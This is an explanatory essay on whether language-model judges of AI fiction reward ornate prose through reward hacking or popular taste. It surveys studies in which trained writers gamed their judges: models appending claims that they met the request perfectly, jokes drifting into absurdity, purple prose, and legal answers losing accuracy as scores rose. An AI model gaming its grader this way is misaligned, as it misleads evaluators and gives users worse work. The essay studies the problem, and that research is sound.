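# Does Ornate AI Prose Game Its Judges or Please Ordinary Readers?

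## The dispute and the ideas needed to follow it

Developers of large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, increasingly use other language models to grade the fiction and poetry their systems write. These model judges score texts or pick the better of two. Developers use the verdicts to rank writing systems on benchmarks and to steer the training of new ones. Model judges often favor polished, ornate prose, and there are two competing explanations. One is that the writing models exploit a flaw in the judges. The other is that the judges' preferences match what most people enjoy, since readers without literary training have repeatedly rated AI poems and stories above human ones.

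Reactions to AI fiction differ. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, had a model rate 100 human stories and 100 AI stories on 11 qualities without telling it which were which. The AI stories averaged 5.00 out of 5 on six of the qualities, including creativity and originality. Human raters, who were not told either, gave the AI stories 3.27 for creativity and the human stories 3.16, a gap too small to count as a difference. Professional writers have also disagreed. The novelist Nick Harkaway found an "elegant emptiness" in a story that an OpenAI model wrote in 2025, according to The Express Tribune, while the novelist Kamila Shamsie admired it. Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, showed people recruited online some winning entries from a flash fiction competition and AI stories built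 on the same premises. The readers generally enjoyed the AI stories more.

Those reactions came from different readers of different stories, so they could all be sound. Whether the judge's top marks are a mistake depends on what the marks are for.

### How a model judge reaches a verdict

A model judge is usually a general-purpose language model given instructions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of the method, includes a prompt that tells the model to act as an impartial judge, explain its view of an answer and then rate it from 1 to 10. For fiction, the instructions often include a rubric, or list of criteria. In *What is Good?* (2026), Moëll asked DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, to score passages from 1 to 10 on prose, depth, craft, voice and impact.

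R1's written reasons are an imperfect guide to its scores. Its reasoning listed vocabulary as a strength, but when Moëll used simpler words in five canonical passages, the scores fell by only 0.41 points on average. Simplifying the structure of the same passages lowered the scores by 2.8 points. R1 also identified several famous authors from their sentences alone, which may have raised their scores.

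Instead of scoring a single text, a judge can read two texts written for the same request and pick one. The judge built in *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) writes principles suited to the request, criticizes both texts in light of them, scores each from 0 to 10, and picks the one with the higher score. Comparing texts avoids the need to define what a 7 means, but it introduces other biases. When Jia and colleagues collected sample verdicts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they presented every pair in both orders, yet the model gave the first text the higher score about 60% of the time.

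### Why fiction needs a judge, and how a verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program makes an attempt, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to make the kinds of attempts that earn high rewards. In mathematics, the reward is easy to compute because a simple rule can compare the final answer with the known one and return +1 if they match or −1 if they don't.

A short story has no correct answer to check it against. *RLMR* (2025) separates the parts of a writing task that can be checked mechanically, such as length and format, from literariness, emotional expression and originality, which require someone's opinion. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) attributes the shift to model judges to the lack of a ground-truth answer. Human readers could give these opinions, but training needs more careful readings than most budgets can pay for. In a story-writing experiment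 in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026), training directly on the best available grader took roughly 100,000 graded samples.

Another argument for model judges is that recognizing a good story is easier than writing one. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) call this the generation-verification gap in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, and tested it with two small Qwen models. Each model wrote several stories for a prompt, compared them all in pairs, and selected the best. The selected stories beat the model's ordinary single attempts more than half the time, and the margin grew as the model had more stories to choose from. However, another language model, GPT-5.2, decided which stories won.

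To turn a judge's verdicts into training, the writing model first produces a group of stories for one prompt, and the judge assigns each a reward. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average from each story's reward, then makes the wording of above-average stories more probable and the wording of below-average ones less so. When the judge uses a rubric, its score is the reward. For comparisons, Motwani and colleagues use the share of the other stories that a story beats. In a group of eight, a story that the judge prefers to five of the other seven gets 5/7, or about 0.71. The group average is 0.5 when every comparison has one winner, so this story is about 0.21 above average. Jia and colleagues use a coarser reward. They pick one story from the group at random, then give +1 to each story that the judge scores above it and −1 to the rest. In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language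 Models* (2025), the judge gives each story a 0 or 1.

This calculation doesn't include how readers respond to the writing. Training strengthens any habit that the judge rates slightly higher, whether the judge's reason is good or bad.

### Proxy reward, target and reward hacking

The proxy reward is the score used in training. It stands in for the target, which is what the score should measure. In this dispute, the target is some group of readers' judgment of the writing. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while the target stays flat or falls. Jia and colleagues describe a crude case in which writing models append long explanations of how perfectly their text meets the request, even when it doesn't.

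Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. A policy, in their vocabulary, is a complete way of behaving; for a writing model, it is the set of probabilities with which the model would produce each possible text in response to each prompt. Let P be the average proxy reward that a policy earns and T the average value of its output on the target. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies A and B such that

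P(B) > P(A) and T(B) < T(A).

In words, some change of policy raises the proxy's expected value and lowers the target's. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. If the owner rewards only attic cleaning, a robot that cleans just the attic earns 1 and a robot that cleans just the other two rooms earns 0, but the owner would prefer the second. If the reward covers the attic and the bedroom, this reversal can't happen, even though cleaning the kitchen still earns nothing. So a proxy can safely leave things out as long as what it leaves out never outweighs what it includes.

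That safety is easily lost. Skalse and colleagues proved that when every possible policy is allowed, including those that act partly at random, any two rewards are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. No model judge will rank every possible way of writing exactly as a group of readers would. Nearly every judge of fiction is therefore hackable, so showing that a judge is hackable is not evidence that a particular writing model has hacked it.

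Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found the 2022 approach too demanding for this reason and proposed a definition closer to how people choose rewards in practice. They require the proxy to correlate with the true reward across the behavior of a starting policy, for instance the writing model before this round of training. This excludes cases such as a "proxy" that is just the target with its sign flipped. Hacking then occurs if optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates this definition and describes it as less strict than the 2022 one. If training a model to write fiction raises the judge's scores but doesn't change how much readers like the stories, it is reward hacking in the broad sense given above but not under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

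Both definitions relate two quantities, and neither can be applied until someone specifies the second. In an invented example, a writing model moves from plain to ornate prose, and the judge's average score rises from 6 to 8. Scores from general readers, people without literary training whom researchers usually recruit online, rise from 5 to 6. Scores from trained readers, who have professional or graduate training in writing or literature, fall from 6 to 4. With the same texts and the same judge, this is reward hacking if the target is trained readers' scores and successful training if the target is general readers' scores.

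It is easy to lose track of whose judgment a published result measures. Ye and Benton found that training against a weak judge soon lowered the scores given by their "expert", but the expert was Claude Opus 4.1, standing in for a human. Their result is good evidence of how Opus rates the stories, but it leaves open what any reader would think. In their survey of the field, *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026) favor measuring individual attributes of narrative over pursuing one general benchmark for its quality.

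### Measuring what readers prefer

The cleanest evidence about readers comes from blind comparisons, in which a person chooses between two texts without knowing who or what wrote them. A text type's win rate is the share of comparisons in which people choose it. If AI stories have a win rate of 70%, readers chose the AI story in seven out of ten comparisons. Choosing at random would give about 50%.

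Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond chance, with 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. For example, if two raters agree on 70% of pairs and chance would give 50%, kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.4.

A win rate near 50% can come from readers who can't tell which text is better, or from two groups with firm and opposite tastes. Kappa helps distinguish these cases.

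### Two readings of the judge's taste

Motwani and colleagues argue that a model trained with a fixed rubric and a fixed judge stops learning to write better and starts "exploiting specific biases" in the judge. In their runs, the training score rose steadily while the win rate against the untrained model stopped improving. Experiments by Christoph Heilig, an academic in Munich, point to one such bias. OpenAI's GPT models consistently gave higher literary ratings to "pseudo-literary" nonsense, according to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026).

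Klinge and colleagues supply most of the case for the other reading, though they don't admire AI fiction. They argue that language models produce kitsch, work that has the outward features of art and is designed for mass appeal. They attribute this partly to companies training models on human ratings of what people like, which makes the training "an engine for promoting outputs with mass appeal." A judge trained the same way could plausibly have absorbed the same popular taste. Its high marks would then predict fairly well what a large public enjoys, even if a novelist finds the result hollow.

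The two explanations lead to different predictions about blind comparisons. If the writer is exploiting a flaw in the judge, general and trained readers should each choose the judge's favorites no more than half the time, and more training should raise the judge's scores without raising the win rate with either group. If the judge has popular taste, general readers should choose its favorites clearly more than half the time, and its kappa with them should be well above zero, though trained readers may still reject the same texts. Rejection by trained readers is therefore compatible with both explanations, and distinguishing them depends on the choices of general readers.

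What a comparison can show also depends on which texts are paired. Many experiments compare human writing with default AI prose, which a model writes from a prompt alone, without further training on a particular author's books. If general readers prefer the AI text, that shows they like it as a whole, but not that they like whatever the judge's rewards added to it. Testing that requires comparing a model's writing from before and after it was trained with those rewards.

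### Ornate prose and fluent prose

People on both sides of this argument tend to run together two styles that language models produce. Ornate prose is dense with figurative language, unusual word pairings and literary signals, whether or not it makes sense:

> Grief hummed its copper algebra through the marrow of the unlit stairs.

Fluent prose is easy to read and states its themes openly:

> She left his coat by the door all winter, because putting it away would have meant he was gone.

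A text can be both fluent and ornate, and much AI fiction alternates between the two. But the explanation for why people enjoy AI stories applies much better to fluent prose than to ornate prose. Klinge and colleagues draw on the Hedonic Fluency Model, a theory from the psychology of art which holds that people like things more when they can process them more easily. By that theory, ornate phrases like "copper algebra" should put general readers off. Evidence that these readers enjoy fluent AI stories is therefore not evidence that they would enjoy the ornate sentences a judge rewards, and may even be slight evidence that they wouldn't.

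Tutone and colleagues measured each story's perplexity, which is high when the wording is hard for a language model to predict. Human raters tended to score predictable stories slightly higher for effectiveness, with a weak correlation of −0.23 between perplexity and their ratings. The model judge also tended to score predictable stories higher on all 11 qualities, even originality and novelty, where surprising wording might be expected to help. That judge seems to have favored conventional writing, while the GPT models in Heilig's tests favored far-fetched writing.

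## Training a writer against a model judge or readers' votes

*Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* describes a full training run against a model judge, from building the judge to having people rate the results. Researchers from Baidu and two Beijing universities trained a small model to write Chinese greetings, the short messages people send for occasions such as the Spring Festival, a new car or an operation. Greetings are much simpler than stories, but they leave plenty of room for metaphor.

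### A judge-trained run from start to finish

The writer was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model small enough to run cheaply. The judge was a powerful general-purpose model given instructions for telling a good greeting from a bad one.

Before training the writer, the researchers improved that prompt by pitting the judge against a separate generator, which produced deliberately bad greetings meant to pass as good ones. The generator's first instructions were to include a phrase that sounded slightly outdated, while the judge's were to check whether a greeting conveyed sincere feeling or mere politeness. The generator received feedback on making its next greeting subtler whenever the judge caught a bad one, and the judge's instructions changed whenever it missed one. A third component, the reflector, tested the judge on greetings with known labels, diagnosed its mistakes and suggested corrections,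 such as giving more weight to emotional flatness. But the prompt had been refined against the generator's faults, and the writer could still find others that the judge would miss.

The researchers then tested the judge on 2,000 greetings from the internet. Users had often clicked on and copied half of them and had mostly ignored the other half. The judge's verdicts matched the users' behavior 85.5% of the time. It passed 97.7% of the popular greetings but also, going by the published figures, about 27% of the unpopular ones. A writer trained against this judge could therefore earn rewards for a fair amount of weak work.

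The judge gave each greeting only a 1 or a 0. When every greeting in a group passes, none scores above the group's average, so the writer learns nothing from that group. This happens in more groups as the pass rate nears 100%, which slows the training.

The pass rates rose sharply, both by the judge's count and by that of human raters:

| Type of request | Who decided | Before training | After training |
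|---|---|---|---|
| Common, such as New Year | Model judge | 56.0% | 96.6% |
| Common, such as New Year | Human raters | 57.6% | 95.0% |
| Less common, such as a new car | Model judge | 52.8% | 93.4% |
| Less common, such as a new car | Human raters | 53.8% | 92.4% |

The same model, trained only to imitate example greetings, reached human pass rates of 90.0% and 86.2%, about five or six points lower than when it was trained against the judge.

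The human raters were 22 employees and interns from outside the research team. All were native Chinese speakers with graduate-level education, and they received detailed instructions for applying a rubric. The paper calls them experts but doesn't describe any literary training. Their education and instructions also set them apart from general readers. For this group, the proxy reward and the target rose together, so the run wasn't reward hacking by their standard.

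That standard was fairly low. The raters gave each greeting 1 to 3 points on five qualities, and a greeting needed a weighted average of 2 to pass. A pass means that a greeting was acceptable, but it is little evidence that anyone would choose it over a plainer one. Creativity rose the most, from 1.96 to 2.65, and its definition in the rubric included unique metaphors.

Readers' reactions to such metaphors are hard to predict. For another part of the project, the researchers had one model list a greeting's merits and another list its faults. When a greeting compared surgery to a spring breeze, the first model listed the poetic comparison as a merit, and the second listed it as a fault for making light of a serious procedure.

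### Turning readers' votes into a reward

Developers can also build a reward from choices that readers have already made. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used votes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where members post story ideas and others write the stories. The researchers paired stories written for the same idea and counted the one with more votes as the winner.

Votes don't reflect only taste, because older stories have had more time to collect them. The researchers therefore kept a pair only if the newer story had more votes. They also required the vote counts to differ by at least 25% and dropped stories with fewer than ten votes. The longer story won 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

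A small model trained on about a million pairs without the length correction did worse on the test and strongly preferred the longer story in most cases. A writer trained against that model would probably have learned to write longer stories, whether or not they were better.

The main type of reward model in the study reads one story at a time and gives it a single number, r. Training adjusts those numbers so that they predict the votes, using the Bradley–Terry formula:

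P(readers prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the two stories have equal scores, the predicted chance is 50%. A lead of one point raises it to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%. Once trained, the model can score a new story without votes, and that score can serve as a reward.

The best models trained this way picked the more popular story in 78% of the test pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without such training, scored 73%, and small untrained models scored below 60%. Asking the trained models to write out their reasoning before choosing lowered their accuracy to 72%.

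People wrote everything in those tests for a forum. To check the reward on AI writing, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then showed 46 general readers recruited online the stories that the reward model scored highest and lowest. The readers chose the highest-scoring story 57% of the time and the lowest-scoring 41%. Claude did no better than chance. The reward therefore partly predicted general readers' taste in AI stories, but the margin is modest for a comparison between the highest- and lowest-scoring of 64 stories.

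The researchers also read 50 of the Reddit pairs. Winning stories often had a surprising twist, a clever punchline or some wordplay. Many losing stories felt dry, and some had confusing plots or strange diction. This is an informal reading of a small sample, but it gives little reason to expect a reward based on these votes to favor ornate prose. The researchers did not train a writer against the reward, so what it would encourage over a long run is unknown. It would also reflect the tastes of Reddit's users, who, the researchers note, are disproportionately male and educated.

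### Pairs without obvious mistakes

Judges can do well on many writing tests by noticing errors. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tried to remove that advantage with WritingPreferenceBench, a set of paired responses. Two creative writing instructors sketched tasks in 51 categories, from fairy tales to product manuals, and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the sketches into full requests. Twenty language models then wrote five responses to each request. An automatic filter discarded about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual problems or ignoring the request.

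After eight hours of training, eleven annotators experienced in evaluating creative work scored the rest from 0 to 3. A 3 meant creative and publishable, and a 2 meant competent but predictable. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least a point, and the lengths were not too far apart. This left 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese ones.

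These choices are closer to trained readers' taste than to general readers'. The instructions also listed one habit of ornate prose among the faults of a text that deserved only a 1: awkward or needlessly technical wording, such as "quantum" outside a scientific context.

Fourteen model judges agreed with the annotators on 53.9% of pairs on average, where guessing would give 50%. Seven reward models averaged 58.2%. The four that output only a number averaged 52.7%, and the three that write out their reasoning first did better, with the best reaching 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. The published English results for two of the number-only models are identical in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error, so the number-only average may be slightly off.

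Accuracy also varied widely by genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the annotators on 80.0% of the English poetry pairs but only 34.8% of the English scripts. For OpenAI's o3, the figures were 72.0% and 21.7%. These figures rest on few pairs, apparently about 25 for poetry and 23 for scripts. But 13 of the 14 judges fell below 50% on English scripts, and only about half would have if they had been guessing. The judges seem to share a preference that conflicts with the annotators', so a writer trained on their verdicts would move toward the scripts these annotators disliked.

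Model judges do better on LitBench, and part of the reason may be who wrote the texts. Claude scored 73% on Reddit stories by people but fell to chance on stories by GPT models, and models wrote every text in WritingPreferenceBench. Training a writer usually means comparing several texts by the same model, so results on AI writing better predict how a judge will perform as a source of reward.

### How the score can rise while the writing gets worse

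A judge with mediocre accuracy can still improve a writer for a while. Continued training can then lead to over-optimization, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the target it stands for peaks and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure this effect carefully, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained a second, imperfect reward model on the gold model's judgments, then optimized a language model against the imperfect one and tracked the gold score. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score at first grew with the square root of a measure of how far the language model had moved from its starting point, and later declined.

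*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a simple way to see why. It treats a judge's score, J, as the sum of the text's true quality, T, the judge's bias, B, and random noise:

J = T + B + noise

Early in training, a writer has many faults that both the judge and readers dislike, such as contradictions or ignored instructions. Fixing them raises T. As those faults run out, the texts in a group differ less in quality, and the rankings depend more on B. Suppose the first hundred steps of training raise T by 2 and B by 0.5, and the next hundred lower T by 1 and raise B by 2. The judge's average score rises by 2.5 and then by another 1, so anyone watching only that score would miss the fall in T.

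The decline isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a judge that adds the same amount to every score still ranks texts correctly, so selecting its favorites does no systematic harm. Training against a judge becomes risky when its error is larger for some kinds of writing than for others, for example if it overrates far-fetched metaphors in particular.

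Later experiments have found the same rise and fall with model judges. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini scoring the answers against a rubric. Every 20 steps, they also had the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the model on a separate set of questions. The two judges' scores on that set rose together at first. Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. In a parallel run on science questions, Claude's score fell by more than 20 points from its peak. When Yang and colleagues left out a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each step, which makes any single trick less reliable, the later decline was smaller, though the best score during training hardly changed.

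Claude stood in for the target in those runs, and its errors could have changed as the answers changed. The legal experiment in *Better Call Reward* (2026) avoids this problem because its questions had correct answers. As the proxy reward rose, accuracy on one set of test questions dropped from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45. By the end of training, the answers were longer and had more citations and legal jargon, but accuracy on a larger set was 43 percentage points lower than before training.

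A similar test for fiction would need readers throughout the training run. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback also slows over-optimization, though each round brings a smaller gain.

### What the jokes and stories turned into

*Generating the Funniest Joke with RL (According to GPT-4.1)*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, describes an informal experiment in which a judge changed a writer's style. Qwen3-8B wrote jokes and GPT-4.1 scored them. At first, GPT-4.1 rated how funny each joke was from 1 to 5, and Qwen soon settled into repeating old classics. GPT-4.1 then used a detailed rubric that also rewarded originality. Scores rose, the jokes became strings of absurdities, and Qwen began adding "bonus jokes" at the end. GPT-4.1 gave one joke with a bonus about a tiny alien spaceship 6 out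 of 10 for humor and 7 for originality.

The author decided that originality counted for too much and asked GPT-4.1 to score humor while taking originality into account. With this change, Qwen drifted toward jokes about the devil scamming people. The author then restarted from an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. According to a reader's description, the eventual winner involved a talking cat, a laser pointer, a portal to a "Realm of Snacks" and mice forming a union. Qwen's prompt included no request for absurdity. The author concluded that Qwen had learned "the sort of garbage that GPT-4.1 likes."

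No one ran a reader study, so the only human verdicts come from the author, who was unimpressed, and a handful of commenters, several of whom agreed. One commenter asked Claude to rate the winning joke. It gave the joke 6 out of 10, then 3 after being told to expect both good and bad jokes and to be completely honest, so a different judging prompt might have discouraged these jokes. Another commenter gave o4-mini stricter instructions about where the humor should come, but still couldn't make sense of the resulting joke. The experiment clearly shows a judge's taste reshaping a writer's output, but a few forum users' reactions aren't enough to establish whether general readers would laugh.

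*POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) addresses ornate prose more directly. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to write stories of up to 4,000 words, using Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. Each group of AI stories also included a human story for the same prompt, which usually scored higher and so gave the model a better example to learn from. The judge's rubric added points for six strengths, including a distinctive voice, well-realized scenes, and thematic and emotional richness, and subtracted points for faults. The researchers added "overwrought language" to the faults only after they saw that models optimized for the strengths "produced systematically purple prose."

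Of its trained models, the team had people evaluate only the one trained with the penalty. Two raters with copyediting experience scored its texts and those of two other models without knowing which model wrote which text. By their scores, the trained model beat its untrained version 67.5% of the time, counting ties as half a win (95% confidence interval 55% to 80%). It roughly tied with a model three times its size. The two raters agreed only modestly, with a weighted kappa (which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones) of 0.36.

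The raters preferred the trained model's writing, but this doesn't show that they enjoyed ornate prose. Both found some of its language heavy, full of jargon or overinsistent. The untrained model was just as ornate. GPT-5.4 rated the untrained model's purple prose at 15.5 out of 20, where higher means worse, and the trained model's at 14.5. The raters' preference must therefore have come mostly from something else, and their comments suggest it was stronger atmosphere and voice.

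One of the trained model's ghost stories opens with the remark that people used to measure rooms in square footage and "now, we must measure them in latency." A model judge gave the story 5 out of 5 for coherence and clarity. One rater saw "an incredible story buried in here" and gave it 4 overall, while the other called it "just bizarre" and gave it 1.

A blind test would settle the matter if it had both general and trained readers choose between the purple stories from before the penalty and the plainer ones from the untouched starting model or an early checkpoint. Rajendhran and colleagues didn't run this test, and their scores during training came from Gemini alone. The greetings study reports human ratings only for finished models, and the joke experiment had no systematic ratings. No published run appears to have tracked both groups' preferences at successive checkpoints, so it is unknown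 when either group's enjoyment would peak, or whether general readers would still enjoy the extra ornament after trained readers had tired of it.

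## Nonsense sentences that GPT models rated as good literature

Researchers can also study a judge's preferences without a training run by having it score texts of known quality. Christoph Heilig, a theologian at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich (LMU), did this with sentences that made less and less sense. According to LMU's *The discourse around AI has quasi-religious overtones* (2025), he leads a research group on early Christian stories and studies how language models affect the interpretation of the New Testament.

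### GPT-5's fiction in August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Heilig soon reported that its fiction could sound literary while making little sense. He argued that OpenAI had optimized GPT-5 to write text that other language models would rate highly, whether or not people found it coherent. Anthropic's model Claude reportedly also judged some of this prose to be literature.

Others noticed the same oddities but explained them differently. In *GPT-5 has a temperature issue*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user complained of confusing stories full of strange word choices. In one, a courier winks "like delivery guys do when they pretend they know your whole life." As the user pointed out, delivery drivers probably don't do this, though the simile reads like a shrewd observation about them.

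The user blamed GPT-5's temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable words. At a low temperature, a model nearly always picks the most probable next word, but raising the temperature makes it pick improbable words more often, and a single odd word can lead to an odd sentence. If that were the whole explanation, GPT-5's fiction should become sensible at a lower temperature. If training had taught GPT-5 to write this way, the strange similes should mostly remain, because they would be among the most probable continuations.

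Temperature can't easily explain why a model would praise nonsense that it reads, which is what Heilig went on to test.

### The man, the rain and the camera

Heilig's 2026 tests began with three plain sentences in which a man walks down a street, it rains, and he sees a surveillance camera. Heilig wrote increasingly far-fetched versions of these and asked GPT models to rate their literary quality out of 10. The Star reported that he repeated the tests many times, changing the phrases to include words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. He tested models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, OpenAI's latest at the time.

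One of the most extreme versions, which GPT rated highly, opens with "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash" and closes with "Photons whispering prayers." Götterdämmerung, the twilight of the gods, is the title of a Wagner opera. "Corpus" and "haemorrhaged" refer to the body, and a cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a piece of data. A patient reader might detect a theme, perhaps the end of the world, but the man and the street are gone and nothing intelligible happens.

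The models consistently scored nonsense above plainer text, even with their reasoning features on. Written reasoning gives a model a chance to detect that it can't explain how photons whisper prayers, but also room to invent a meaning.

The Star didn't publish the scores or the number of repeats, so the size of the effect is unclear. An increase from 5 to 6 and an increase from 3 to 9 would both fit its description. Even the smaller increase could affect how a model learns to write if it were trained on such scores.

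It is also unclear which feature of the sentences the models liked. As Heilig's versions became less meaningful, they also gained rarer words and more imagery. A judge might reward the imagery and simply ignore the loss of sense. Separating these would take a version that is ornate but still describes the scene, such as this invented one:

> Rain bled down the lens as the camera followed him home.

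A judge that scored the photon sentence higher than this one would reward a writer in training for abandoning sense. If the judge ignored meaning and scored the two equally, the writer would drift into nonsense only if that made dense imagery easier to produce.

Some evidence from other models points to indifference to nonsense. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with versions post-trained to act as assistants. When asked which of two stories was more creative, both base models passed a basic competence check, and every post-trained judge failed it. When the text was scrambled, some of the post-trained judges stopped telling the stories apart and kept choosing the one in a particular position. Those judges didn't favor scrambled text, but their choices wouldn't have discouraged a writer from producing it.

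Heilig also added nonsense to arguments and asked GPT to evaluate them. The nonsense made some evaluations more favorable and others less. The problem therefore extends beyond literary taste, but a writer couldn't gain by adding nonsense to every argument and would have to learn when it helps. Heilig's larger worry is that AI agents with aesthetic preferences will act in ways that seem irrational to people, and that models judging one another's work will pass those preferences on to later versions.

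His publications have made the effect harder to track. After he published a similar experiment in August 2025, he noticed GPT calling some of his test phrases a "literary experiment." He took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had modified the model to recognize them, but the phrases might also have reached GPT through training data or a web search. Either way, a low score for an old phrase is no longer good evidence that the judge has improved, so any retest needs new phrases. No published retest appears to cover models after GPT-5.4 or to test the same series of sentences on several companies' models.

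### How people respond to nonsense

Henry Shevlin, associate director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge, told AFP that GPT models' tendency to rate nonsense highly could leave processes with little human oversight "ripe for exploitation," such as the review of submissions at academic journals that use language models. But he doubted "that it's so very different for human beings," arguing that almost every form of intelligence has blind spots and biases.

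Two months later, a panel chaired by the novelist Louise Doughty chose "The Serpent in the Grove" over 7,806 rivals as a regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. In New Statesman's *art against the machine* (2026), a heavy user of AI systems describes recognizing GPT's rhythms within a few sentences of the story and saying so on X. The claim that AI wrote the story is an allegation. Even if it's true, it shows that experienced readers can admire AI prose, not that they admire nonsense.

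The Star's account mentions no human ratings of Heilig's sentences. The closest evidence comes from a psychology paper, *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues, 2015), which studied how people react to impressive-sounding but empty statements. It used grammatical sentences made of randomly arranged buzzwords, such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty." *Culture as a Moderator of Epistemically Suspect Beliefs*, a later study that reused some of the sentences, traces them to two websites that shuffle profound-sounding words into a fixed grammar.

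Participants rated each sentence from 1, "not at all profound," to 5, "very profound." A group of 198 people gave 30 such sentences an average rating of 2.56, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. *Misperceiving Bullshit as Profound* reported an average of 2.66 from other participants, who rated ten of the sentences. Their individual averages had a standard deviation of 0.85, so if these followed a bell curve, about a third of the participants rated the nonsense above 3 on average. Shevlin is therefore right that plenty of people find depth in meaningless sentences, though most find only a little.

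Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, gave the same 30 sentences to GPT-4 and several smaller models, repeating each test 20 times. GPT-4's average rating was 3.70, more than a point above the human average. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.7 made no significant difference to the models' ratings, which supports treating the judging problem as separate from the forum user's complaint.

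GPT-4 also gave higher ratings than people did to motivational sayings and to banal statements, such as that newborn babies need constant attention. Uniform inflation of this kind would do little harm in training, so several of the smaller models were a greater concern. Flan-T5 and Vicuna overrated only the nonsense, and Llama-2 overrated it more than the other statements. By contrast, Tk-Instruct underrated even the motivational sayings.

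Herrera-Berg and colleagues also tried to improve the ratings by changing the prompt. Giving GPT-4 one or three examples lowered its ratings of nonsense to about the human level, but the same prompts didn't fix the smaller models' ratings. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had no such effect, but the models were allowed to output only the rating, so they may have had no chance to write out any reasoning. Heilig's tests used models with built-in reasoning, so they are better evidence that thinking longer doesn't solve the problem.

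People and GPT-4 both ranked motivational sayings highest, nonsense second and banal statements last. Like Heilig's GPT models, people put empty but impressive sentences above plain, meaningful ones. However, the participants were rating profundity, not literary quality, so the result supports Shevlin less strongly than it may seem to. A remark about newborn babies deserves a low score for profundity, but three plain sentences about a man in the rain could still open a good story.

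The sentences also differ in how easy they are to read. Pennycook's "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty" is short and grammatical, while Heilig's most extreme version is a series of disjointed fragments. If people like what they can process easily, as the Hedonic Fluency Model predicts, they should rate Heilig's fragments lower than Pennycook's sentences. A Swedish study, *Bullshit-sensitivity predicts prosocial behavior*, suggests that even Pennycook's sentences would get low ratings. Its participants rated how meaningful such sentences were on a scale from 1 to 6, and one very similar to the "hidden meaning" sentence averaged 2.62.

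Newer models may still be more prone than people to see connections that aren't there. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, with people recruited online, about 100 for each of three tasks. In one task, two thirds of the reports about each of two companies were positive, but the larger company had twice as many reports. People chose to invest in the smaller company more than 40% of the time. Most models chose it less often, which Mai and colleagues treat as an illusion because the proportion of positive reports was the same for both companies.

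That interpretation is debatable, because more reports are a fair reason to feel surer about a company, and an investor who dislikes uncertainty could sensibly pick the larger one. Another task is more relevant to Heilig's sentences. Participants read about events that might or might not be connected and rated the link from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "uncertain." The models tended to build causal stories out of these events. A judge that does this might also find a story in a sentence about a hash, a void and photons, but Mai and colleagues didn't test prose.

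### Where GPT-5's style came from

Heilig measured which writing GPT models rate highly. Because GPT-5's own writing resembles it, he infers that OpenAI's training caused the style. Training against a model judge can produce such a style. Rajendhran and colleagues got systematically purple prose when they optimized for a judge's rubric, and Qwen's jokes became strings of absurdities after training on GPT-4.1's scores. These cases make Heilig's explanation plausible, but they aren't evidence of how OpenAI trained GPT-5.

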